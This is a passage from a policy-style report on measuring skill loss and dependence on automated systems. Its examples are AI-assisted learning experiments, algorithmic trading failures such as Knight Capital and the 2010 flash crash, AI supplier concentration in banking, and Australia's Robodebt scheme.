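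The Polish result is therefore an early warning that nobody has confirmed. A better study would randomly assign centres to receive AI now or a year later. Throughout the study, doctors at every centre would be tested while working without AI. The centres still waiting for AI would show how much detection changes for other reasons.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Experiments on learning are easier to run because researchers can choose at random who gets AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers were asked to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All then took a quiz without AI.

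According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. Shen and Tamkin's paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers without AI made more errors while they worked and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how to debug.

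Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted them into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
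| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI and may have been slightly faster. But the groups were tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, perhaps the better ones were more likely to ask about concepts. An employer who told everyone to do this might not get the same results.

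The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. The assistant could only answer in a chat window, while agents now edit the code themselves, and Anthropic expects agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant would.

A later experiment with a coding agent partly supports this. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code, and half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent built better websites but scored much lower on questions about how their own code worked. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, despite starting with better code.

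Students who knew more about web programming beforehand built better websites with the chatbot, but with the agent, novices did as well as experts, and only their answers to questions about their code showed who knew more. A manager who judged staff by their finished work would learn very little about their skills once they had an agent. The students preferred the agent even though they felt they understood less, so staff may not complain about losing skills.

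An employer that runs such tests will probably have to supervise them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

### Trials in which AI did no harm, or helped

Researchers at the University of Minnesota gave some students in a group of about 100 law students AI for the early stages of a legal project, then took it away. The students who had used AI later understood the legal principles no worse than the others, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. They also did better in the later work without AI, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Schwarcz thinks AI gave them a better grasp of the relevant law, and that legal training teaches people to question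 the answers they get. Training in some other professions may not teach this.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also found a benefit. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those who used AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Fan notes that the gains were mostly among students who asked for explanations, and that students who had AI write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had AI.

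The design of an AI tool can also affect whether people lose skills. In a trial with about 1,000 high-school students that Fan describes, Bastani and colleagues found that a standard AI tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. A bank could apply the same idea by having its loan model highlight the important parts of a file for trainees without showing them its recommendation.

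AI can also reduce effort without affecting skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading comprehension questions, about half of them with AI at first. After losing the AI, this group got 76% of the last three questions right, compared with 89% for people who never had it, and skipped more questions. The experiment was too short for adults to lose reading skill, so they were probably trying less hard. An institution that measured only scores could mistake reduced effort for lost skill, so it should also record how often people skip a case and how long they spend on each one.

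These results don't establish whether AI generally makes people less skilled. The harm is usually greatest when people let AI do the thinking, but Fan points out that no trial has randomly assigned how much of the thinking people do themselves. A bank that knows 80% of its staff use AI can therefore infer almost nothing from that about whether they are losing skills, and has to test them to find out.

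### The supply of future experts

To judge whether it will have enough experts in ten years, an institution can track how many beginners it hires, how much supervised practice they get, and how many people are certified to do the work without AI. Tests of current staff don't show whether there will be enough experts by then.

Suppose a bank has 100 officers certified to assess loans unaided. Four retire every year, and a recruit needs five years to qualify, so the bank normally hires four recruits a year. It then gives the beginners' work to a model and stops hiring. The number of certified officers stays at 100 for five years, because people already in training keep qualifying, and then falls by four a year. If the bank notices the decline in year ten, when 80 officers are left, and starts hiring again, only 60 will be left when the first new recruits qualify in year 15. The bank could have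 seen the problem coming ten years earlier from its hiring figures.

Some evidence suggests that junior hiring is already falling. Accountants Daily's *The silent cost of AI efficiency* cites a Stanford study of payroll records, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, fell by 13% between 2022 and August 2025. Employment of more experienced people in the same occupations was stable or growing. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* describes a study of 76 million job advertisements from 2014 to 2023, which found that companies posted about five fewer advertisements requiring accounting skills for each AI specialist they hired. Neither study proves that AI caused the decline, and firms also cut junior jobs when they expect less business. The share of juniors among Anthropic's technical hires also fell, but a fast-growing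 company can hire as many juniors as before while their share shrinks, so Anthropic should report both the number and the share.

Hiring beginners achieves little if they spend their days approving a model's work. The amount of supervised practice they get is a better measure than the number hired, and in some professions there are rough estimates of how much they need. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees needed about 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate. A hospital should count colonoscopies with and without AI separately, because trainees may learn less from those done with AI. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* describes eight French radiology trainees who read chest X-rays with 81% accuracy before they had AI and 86% with it. When the AI was removed, their accuracy returned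 to its original level, so they had neither lost skill nor gained any from using it.

Other AI tools help beginners learn. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports a trial in which 12 radiology trainees learned to read breast ultrasound scans. Those who learned with computer assistance scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The Journal of Accountancy's *How will accountants learn new skills when AI does the work* describes an AI tool that shows junior accountants the problems in their spreadsheets before their manager sees the work. If such feedback helps beginners learn faster, they may need fewer hours of practice, and an institution that counted only hours would mistake the drop for a loss of skill.

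Counting certified staff avoids this problem, provided that certification requires passing a test without AI and expires unless staff retake it. Otherwise a loan officer who qualified in 2015 would count as able to assess loans unaided for the rest of her career, even if she hadn't done so for ten years. In medicine, there is little evidence on whether beginners who train with AI ever learn to work without it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that researchers concerned about this acknowledge having no direct evidence from medical training and rely on theories of learning and studies outside medicine.

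### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill is often harmless. Most accountants would struggle to add a long column of figures by hand as quickly as their predecessors did, but calculators are almost never wrong and are easy to replace. A less dependable tool can still be worth having. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they have AI, in 34% with it, and in 22% without it once they have become used to it. Patients as a whole still benefit as long as the AI is available for more than half of colonoscopies.

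This calculation assumes that the AI keeps working as well as it did at first. If it starts to miss adenomas, doctors who can no longer find them unaided may not notice, and detection could fall well below 28% even while the AI is still in use. Losing a skill matters most when people need it to check the tool. Accountants Daily makes the same point about senior accountants who review AI-generated tax analysis. They learned to spot mistakes by doing the junior work that AI now does.

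An institution therefore has to decide which skills its staff need to check AI's work. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exactly how to write a command will matter less as AI improves, but that people will still need to debug code, read it and understand the concepts behind it in order to oversee AI. The AI users in their study fell furthest behind in debugging.

Institutions can sometimes check a tool without having the skill it replaces. A hospital could notice that its AI was failing if the hospital's detection rate fell below other hospitals' rates, or if more of its patients developed cancer soon after a clear colonoscopy. But the comparison would not reveal the problem if all the hospitals used the same AI and it deteriorated everywhere at once, and the cancers would take years to appear. A bank that checked its AI by waiting for loan defaults would face a similar delay.

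Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off. Not everyone has to keep every skill. A bank could have ten of its 100 officers assess real applications without the model every week and compare their decisions with its recommendations. Ten officers could probably detect a serious fault in the model, but they could not take over the work of the other 90 if the bank had to switch the model off.

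## What finance shows about dependence on automated systems

Stock and futures exchanges let computers take over much of their trading long before banks gave any work to AI agents. Regulators have collected figures on automated trading for more than a decade and have studied its software failures in detail. They have also developed ways to measure how much banks depend on outside suppliers. A bank could be stuck with a loan model if it could not replace the supplier, even if its officers kept all their skills.

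### How much trading do algorithms do?

In algorithmic trading, software decides the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement. High-frequency trading is a very fast form, in which firms may buy and resell within seconds. Official estimates differ widely between markets and methods.

| Market | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US shares, around 2010 | 50% of volume or more | High-frequency trading |
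| EU shares, 2013 | 24% or 43% of value | High-frequency trading, by two methods |
| US currency futures, 2012–2014 | Almost 80% of volume | Trades with an automated order on at least one side |
| Worldwide spot currency trading, 2020 | 10–20% of volume | Algorithms that carry out a client's order |

The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had the best data because traders had to label each order as manual or automated. Its staff reached the headline figure of 80% by counting every trade with an automated order on at least one side. If each of those trades paired an automated order with a manual one, software placed only 40% of the orders by volume.

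The European Securities and Markets Authority had no such labels for its study of 100 stocks. Its lower estimate counts only firms whose main business is high-frequency trading, which leaves out the fast trading desks of large banks. Its higher estimate counts any firm that often changes or cancels its orders in a stock within a tenth of a second, which includes the banks but also some of their slower trading. The Bank for International Settlements' low figure for spot currency trading leaves out the software that dealers use to set their own prices.

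A high share of algorithmic trading does not show that people have lost control. A pension fund manager may decide to sell $10 million of stock and let an algorithm split the sale into hundreds of small orders. She chose what to sell and how much, and she can cancel the rest of the sale if she doesn't like the price. Algorithms' share of trading is also much the same on days when markets work well and on days when they fail, so tracking it would not have helped anyone predict either of the failures below.

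### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs made unintended trades for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an order against Knight the following year.

In late July, Knight had installed new code on the system that sent its orders to exchanges, to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. A technician left the new code off one of the system's eight servers, and no colleague checked the work.

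The new code reused a software switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. When the new programme began on 1 August, customers' orders with the switch on reached the eighth server and started Power Peg.

Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It should have stopped once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer ordered. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders.

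Knight's engineers saw that something was wrong but could not find the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which let incoming orders start Power Peg on those servers too. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over four million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

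The loss averaged about $10 million for every minute the program ran, although its final size also depended on the prices Knight got when it closed these positions. The staff had 45 minutes to recognise the fault and stop the system, which is a long time for that task. They did not need to review the trades individually, which no one could have done at that speed.

Knight's staff also had earlier warnings. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, the firm's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's monitoring tool displayed the positions but raised no alarm, so staff could notice them only if they were looking at it.

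Knight survived the week because investors put in $400 million, and a competitor merged with it in 2013.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Knight's losses came from a fault at one firm. Two years earlier, US markets plunged even though the main programs involved apparently worked as intended.

On 6 May 2010, a fund company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

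The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. Prices in the futures market started to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

This account comes from a joint SEC and CFTC report. Economists have disputed how much of the crash the fund's sale explains, and a trader in London later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day. Even so, the fund company could have checked its algorithm thoroughly and found nothing wrong, because the danger came partly from how other firms' programs reacted to it.

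### Limits that work at machine speed

Regulators mostly responded by requiring automatic limits and ways to stop trading, rather than by reducing the amount of automation.

*Circuit breakers* pause trading after large price moves. For most of the trading day, US exchanges now reject trades in a large company's shares at prices more than 5% from the recent average. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

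*Pre-trade limits* block an order before it reaches the market. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 requires brokers to reject orders that are obviously wrong or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under it.

*Kill functions* cancel orders that have not yet been filled. Since 2018, EU rules have required algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, on every exchange. A kill function doesn't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have held any shares it bought before someone used one.

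These limits let people control a process too fast for them to follow, as long as they choose the limits well and someone checks that the software applies them. A bank whose loan model normally approves 50 loans an hour, for example, could have the system stop and call an officer if approvals reach 150 in an hour. Such a limit would catch a sudden fault like Knight's but not a model that slowly starts to favour the wrong borrowers, because the number of approvals might never change.

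### What UK financial firms report about AI

The most detailed official figures on AI in finance come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the results for 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks.

Three-quarters of the firms surveyed used AI, a figure the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still cites. The plan also cites a government survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The two surveys covered different kinds of firms, and large firms adopt AI much more often than small ones.

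Firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but that only 2% were fully autonomous. The Bank of England describes 24% of the uses with automated decisions as semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions itself but people are supposed to oversee the critical or ambiguous ones.

Large international banks had a median of 49 AI uses each, so if 2% were fully autonomous, that would be about one system per bank. The survey counts systems rather than decisions, so that one system could make as many decisions as the model that Hsu and colleagues describe, which accepts or declines card payments within milliseconds. Firms rated 16% of all uses as highly material to their business, but the headline figures do not show how many of these were fully autonomous.

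The survey also predates most of the recent growth in AI agents. According to Hsu and colleagues, the American bank BNY now reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform. They add that many financial institutions struggle to say which agents are in use, what those agents may do and what would contain them. A bank in that position could not accurately answer the survey's question about autonomy.

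### Do the firms understand their systems?

When surveyed by the Bank of England, 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly understood it. Firms said they understood suppliers' models less well than their own. These are self-assessments, and a firm that knows little about a system may not realise how much it is missing. A better test would be to question the staff who run the system, as in the comprehension audits proposed for AI companies.

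Four-fifths of the firms using AI had some method for explaining their models' outputs. The most common method ranks the inputs by how much they affect a model's predictions. The credit officer could learn from it that income usually matters more than age, but she would still have to judge whether the model was right about a particular borrower.

Firms were more confident about who was responsible, with 84% reporting that someone was accountable for their overall approach to AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop. An accountable executive has a good reason to pay for tests and limits, which may protect customers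 better than a reviewer with two minutes per file. But the 84% figure measures formal authority, and it would be the same even if the executives had no way to change what the systems did.

### Reliance on suppliers

Outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses that firms reported in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The share was highest in human resources (65%) and in risk and compliance (64%). For control, the reliance on suppliers is more worrying in risk and compliance, because those departments are supposed to check the rest of the firm.

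Reliance on suppliers may be higher than reported. According to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), some firms count a supplier's model as their own once they have modified it, while others still count it as the supplier's. Two banks that use the same modified model could therefore report it differently.

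The Financial Stability Board wrote its report to help supervisors monitor AI, and proposed indicators that cover much more than adoption. The table shows those most relevant to control.

| Subject | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Extent of automated decision-making and of human involvement |
| Use of suppliers | Share of AI applications that come from suppliers, use pre-trained models or run outside the firm's premises |
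| Criticality | Number of AI services whose failure would seriously disrupt the firm |
| Concentration | Suppliers' market shares; number of critical services from one supplier or closely connected ones |
| Substitutability | Cost of switching; time to switch; number of competitive suppliers |
| Similar behaviour | Number of firms that use the same pre-trained model or training data |

Supervisors collect few of these indicators so far. The board surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and received 28 responses. Fewer than half gathered monitoring data every year, and none gathered it more often. Most asked firms how many AI applications they had and where they came from. A few asked which applications were critical, usually relying on the firms' own judgement. The board found little sign that anyone was studying in depth how easily firms could replace a service.

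The last row of the table covers the kind of interaction behind the flash crash. If a hundred investment firms ask the same AI model whether to sell, they may all sell at once, even if an attentive person at each firm approves its trades. The board says there is still little evidence that AI makes markets move together, and no direct measure of whether it does. Studying what happens when a system fails is one promising approach. The board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume and price variability. This suggests that some investors already relied on ChatGPT, although it doesn't show whether they let it decide for them.

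In 2026, the Financial Stability Board moved from monitoring to advising firms on how to use AI. It published a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in June and final guidance on 15 October. In the final version, the board asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The board also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

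A bank could publish useful data on how often its agents reached a trigger for human review, and how often the reviewer changed the outcome. But the bank also sets the triggers. If it lets agents lend up to €50,000 without approval, instead of €10,000, they will stop for people less often, and a reader who doesn't know about the change might think the agents had improved.

### Calculating concentration

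Economists often summarise suppliers' market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first supplier's market share in per cent, s₂ the second's, and so on. The index is 100², or 10,000, when one supplier has the whole market, and 100 when a hundred suppliers have equal shares. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated when they assess mergers.

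Suppose four companies supply all the loan models in a country, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The HHI is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Suppose all the suppliers except the second-largest run their models on the same cloud service, and the second-largest uses another. The two cloud services then have shares of 70% and 30%, and the HHI rises to 5,800 (4,900 + 900). A bank that bought models from the largest and smallest suppliers as a precaution would lose both if the shared cloud service failed. Supervisors therefore have to look at suppliers' own suppliers, which the Financial Stability Board describes as one of the hardest parts of the problem.

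The Bank of England asked firms to list their top three suppliers of AI models, cloud services and data, then counted how often each supplier was named. The top three model suppliers received 44% of mentions, up from 18% in 2022. For cloud services, the top three received 73%, slightly less than before. The Financial Stability Board later described the cloud figure as a share of usage, but the survey did not measure usage.

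Counting how often banks name each AI supplier can greatly understate their dependence on one company. If every bank named three suppliers but sent 90% of its AI work to the same one, that company would receive only a third of the mentions. Supervisors could instead weight suppliers by spending, by the number of decisions or by the size of the banks they serve. Each would measure something slightly different, but all three would show that company's dominance better than a count of names.

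An individual bank can be at risk even when the HHI is low. If 20 suppliers each serve 5% of the market, the HHI is only 500, but each bank may have a single supplier it cannot replace quickly.

### Substitutability and time to switch

To judge how replaceable a supplier is, a bank has to know whether a suitable alternative exists, what switching would cost and how long it would take. Public rankings of AI models give some idea of which ones perform similarly at a similar price, but they don't show whether another model would work with the bank's own records.

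The time to switch should include every step needed before the replacement makes real decisions. The credit officer's bank might need one month to choose a new loan model, two to connect it to its records and three to test it on old loans, for a total of six months. If the bank could manage without a model for two weeks, the gap would be five and a half months. Taking six months to replace a system that sorts marketing emails would be no problem, because the bank could manage without it for that long.

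Such estimates are probably optimistic if nobody has tried to switch. They also usually assume that only one bank is switching. If a large supplier failed, all its customers would turn to the remaining suppliers at once, and some would have to wait.

A bank can reduce this dependence by using a model whose parameters are public, because it can keep a copy and run it on its own computers. The supplier then can't withdraw the model or change it remotely. But the bank needs staff who can maintain the model, and running it locally doesn't make its decisions easier to understand.

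### Supplier registers in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for IT services and make the register available to supervisors. For services that support critical or important functions, the register covers how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether the firm has an exit plan, whether it could bring the work back in-house and what would happen if the service stopped.

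The registers provide much better data on dependence than a voluntary survey can. Supervisors can combine them to see which suppliers many firms share. In November 2025, the European supervisory authorities used the registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical to the financial sector, which puts them under direct EU oversight. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

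The registers have two weaknesses for tracking AI. Their standard service categories do not include AI, so a supplier's loan model might appear as data analysis or cloud software. They also list contracts, but the Financial Stability Board notes that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract. A bank that used a free downloaded model to assess every loan might have nothing to enter in the register.

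Firms also assess for themselves how replaceable their suppliers are. Supervisors could check these assessments by comparing firms that use the same service for the same purpose. If one bank calls a supplier easy to replace and another calls it irreplaceable, at least one probably needs to redo its assessment.

### What US model guidance leaves out

American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. In *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve and two other agencies ask banks to test their models, monitor the results and have independent experts challenge them. These experts should have enough standing in the bank to bring about changes, which is close to the authority that meaningful review requires.

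A footnote describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. It would apply to the statistical model that scores the credit officer's loan files, but not to an agent that collected the documents, wrote the assessment and recommended a decision.

The footnote that excludes these systems also says that a bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC (2026), the national bank regulator that co-issued the guidance, has a separate framework for examiners on what it calls "Super Intelligence". It covers agents and includes sections on human oversight, suppliers and resilience.

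The exclusion makes measurement harder. Hsu and colleagues argue that it has made it harder for regulators to compare agents across banks, because there is no shared way of describing them. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models, and the guidance sets out what a useful one contains. If a bank leaves out agents because they are out of scope, its inventory could stay the same length while agents take over more of the work.

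The Federal Reserve expects banks to understand and monitor the older kinds of models they get from suppliers, but acknowledges that a supplier may not share its code, data or methods. A bank can still learn how often such a model was wrong by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did, but it may not learn why.

### Dependence without loss of control

A bank can depend completely on a supplier while its own people make all the important decisions. In April 2015, Bloomberg's trading terminals stopped working around the world for a couple of hours. Traders relied on them so heavily that the UK government postponed a sale of £3 billion of short-term debt. Officials decided how to respond, and Bloomberg's system had never decided how much the government should borrow.

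Knight Capital's staff lost control of its trading system for 45 minutes, even though the firm had written the faulty software itself and ran it on its own servers. Neither a supplier register nor a measure of concentration in the trading software market, such as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), would have revealed this risk.

Supplier dependence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for loss of control. It matters most when the supplier's system determines outcomes and the bank can't inspect it, refuse changes to it or replace it. Suppose the bank buys its loan model as a service, and the supplier updates it overnight. The model now recommends refusing many self-employed applicants it would have accepted before the update. If the officers follow its recommendations, the bank's lending policy has changed without anyone at the bank deciding to change it. Hsu and colleagues make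 a similar point about agents, whose risks can change when a supplier updates the underlying model.

In this example, people may still be in control, but they work for the supplier. If its engineers deliberately made the model stricter, those responsible for the bank would have lost practical control of its lending to another company rather than to AI. If the engineers had only retrained the model on new data and did not know that it now treated self-employed people differently, nobody would have chosen the new policy.

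The supplier's market share and the time needed to switch would be the same in both cases. To detect the change, the bank could run each new version on a fixed set of old loan files before using it and count how many recommendations differ. It could then report how many updates changed its lending in the past year and how many of those its staff had approved beforehand.

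## Whether automated decisions and processes can be stopped or undone

Reversibility is the ability to undo a decision, or to return a process to human operation, at an acceptable cost and in time to matter. Suppose a bank discovers that an overnight update from its supplier made the loan model refuse self-employed applicants who should have got loans. The bank has to correct the refusals it has already sent, stop the model from producing more, and find another way to decide new applications. It may manage one of these tasks and fail at the others, so each needs its own indicators.

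| Level | Indicators |
|---|---|
| A single decision | Appeal rate; proportion of appeals upheld; time to remedy; harm that remains |
| A running process | Time to halt; time to carry out an ordered change |
| The whole institution | Time to return to human operation; volume people can then handle; staff still able to do the work; cost of leaving the system |

Whether people can undo an automated decision depends on how soon they notice the mistake, as well as on the type of action. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of AI agents' actions as irreversible, but a reversible action can still do permanent harm. A bank could reverse a mistaken loan refusal in a minute, for example, but that wouldn't help an applicant who had already lost the house.

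### What appeals can show

The appeal rate is the proportion of adverse decisions that people challenge. A low rate may mean that nearly all the decisions are right. It may also mean that people don't know they can appeal, can't find out how the decision was made, or have given up hope of winning. The proportion of appeals that succeed does not distinguish between these explanations.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
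|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal, all successfully | 80 | 80 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal and lose | 20 | 20 |
| Appeal rate | 1% | 1% |
| Appeals upheld | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals never corrected | 20 | 1,920 |

The two banks have the same values on both appeal indicators, though Bank B leaves almost a hundred times as many mistakes uncorrected. A bank could find out which of the two it resembles by rechecking a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. In 200 such files, Bank A would probably find one mistake at most, and Bank B about 39.

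American health insurance shows how few people may appeal even when their chances are good. In 2023, private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme, which mostly covers older people, denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those, according to the health research organisation KFF. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so it doesn't follow that four-fifths of the other denials were wrong too. But nobody could reasonably take the low appeal rate as evidence that the denials were sound. (The figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved.)

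A low success rate for appeals is also hard to interpret, because the person who hears the appeal may defer to the same automated score as the person who made the decision. An institution can reduce this problem by having someone reconsider the case without seeing the score.

Time to remedy should run from the original decision until the person receives the money or service they were owed. The measure should also include open cases, since an institution could otherwise improve its average by never finishing the hardest ones.

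### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented cases of an institution failing to correct automated decisions. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used it to reclaim welfare payments it believed people should not have received. Robodebt was a simple automated rule, not AI.

The rule, known as income averaging, spread the income in a person's tax office records evenly over the fortnights under review. It then compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. If the two differed, the person had to explain why, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). If they did not provide enough information, the department decided that they owed a debt. It could then take the money from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

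Averaging annual income gives the right fortnightly figure only if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of 13 fortnights. She receives a demand for A$2,600 that she does not owe.

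Casual and seasonal work is common among people who claim benefits, so such cases were not rare. Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy who analysed the data for the official inquiry, warned about the flaw in 2017. He told ANU Reporter, the Australian National University's magazine, that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes many recipients as ill-equipped to understand or challenge the basis of the debts. Someone who receives a demand about a job they had five years earlier may no longer have the payslips. Their silence would have been poor evidence that the debts were accurate, particularly as the department treated a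 failure to explain a discrepancy as a reason to claim a debt.

### The warnings

The government had warnings before the scheme began. In November 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to consider what people actually earned each fortnight. A policy adviser also warned in a note at the time that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the law would have to change.

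By March, that warning had disappeared. The proposal prepared for the Cabinet did not mention legal risk and indicated that no new law was needed. It also did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry set up in 2022, established this sequence, and the Federal Court quotes its findings at length. Ministers had formal authority over the scheme, but the Cabinet approved it without being told about the legal risk, which might have led them to reject it.

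More warnings came once the scheme was running. By the end of 2016, it faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian banking regulator's summary of the inquiry's report. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. According to a University of Sydney account (2023), the government avoided the consequences by never appealing these defeats to the tribunal's second tier, where a ruling would have carried more weight. It also ended the first test case in May 2019 by cancelling the debt when the case was about to reach the Federal Court. It nearly ended the second case the same way that November, but would not agree to pay interest on the money it had taken.

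In these cases, individual appeals worked but the scheme continued. An institution should therefore also track how often a successful appeal leads it to change the rule or look for other people with the same problem. For Robodebt, that figure would have been close to zero for years.

The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission recommended, among other remedies, that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. This would make a legal warning harder to overlook, but somebody would still have to act on it.

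How much senior officials knew remains in dispute. In 2021, the judge found little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful and thought a massive blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The documents supported allegations that some officials had known or been recklessly indifferent, but the parties settled before the allegations went to trial.

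### Thirteen years to put it right

The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone in November 2019 and promised refunds the following May. By the time the class action was first settled, about a year after the scheme stopped, the government had repaid A$707.9 million, or 94% of what it had collected.

Other measures look much worse. A refund does not compensate people for the time they went without the money. The first settlement added A$112 million, mainly in place of interest. After the Royal Commission, the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and the court approved the agreement in June 2026. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

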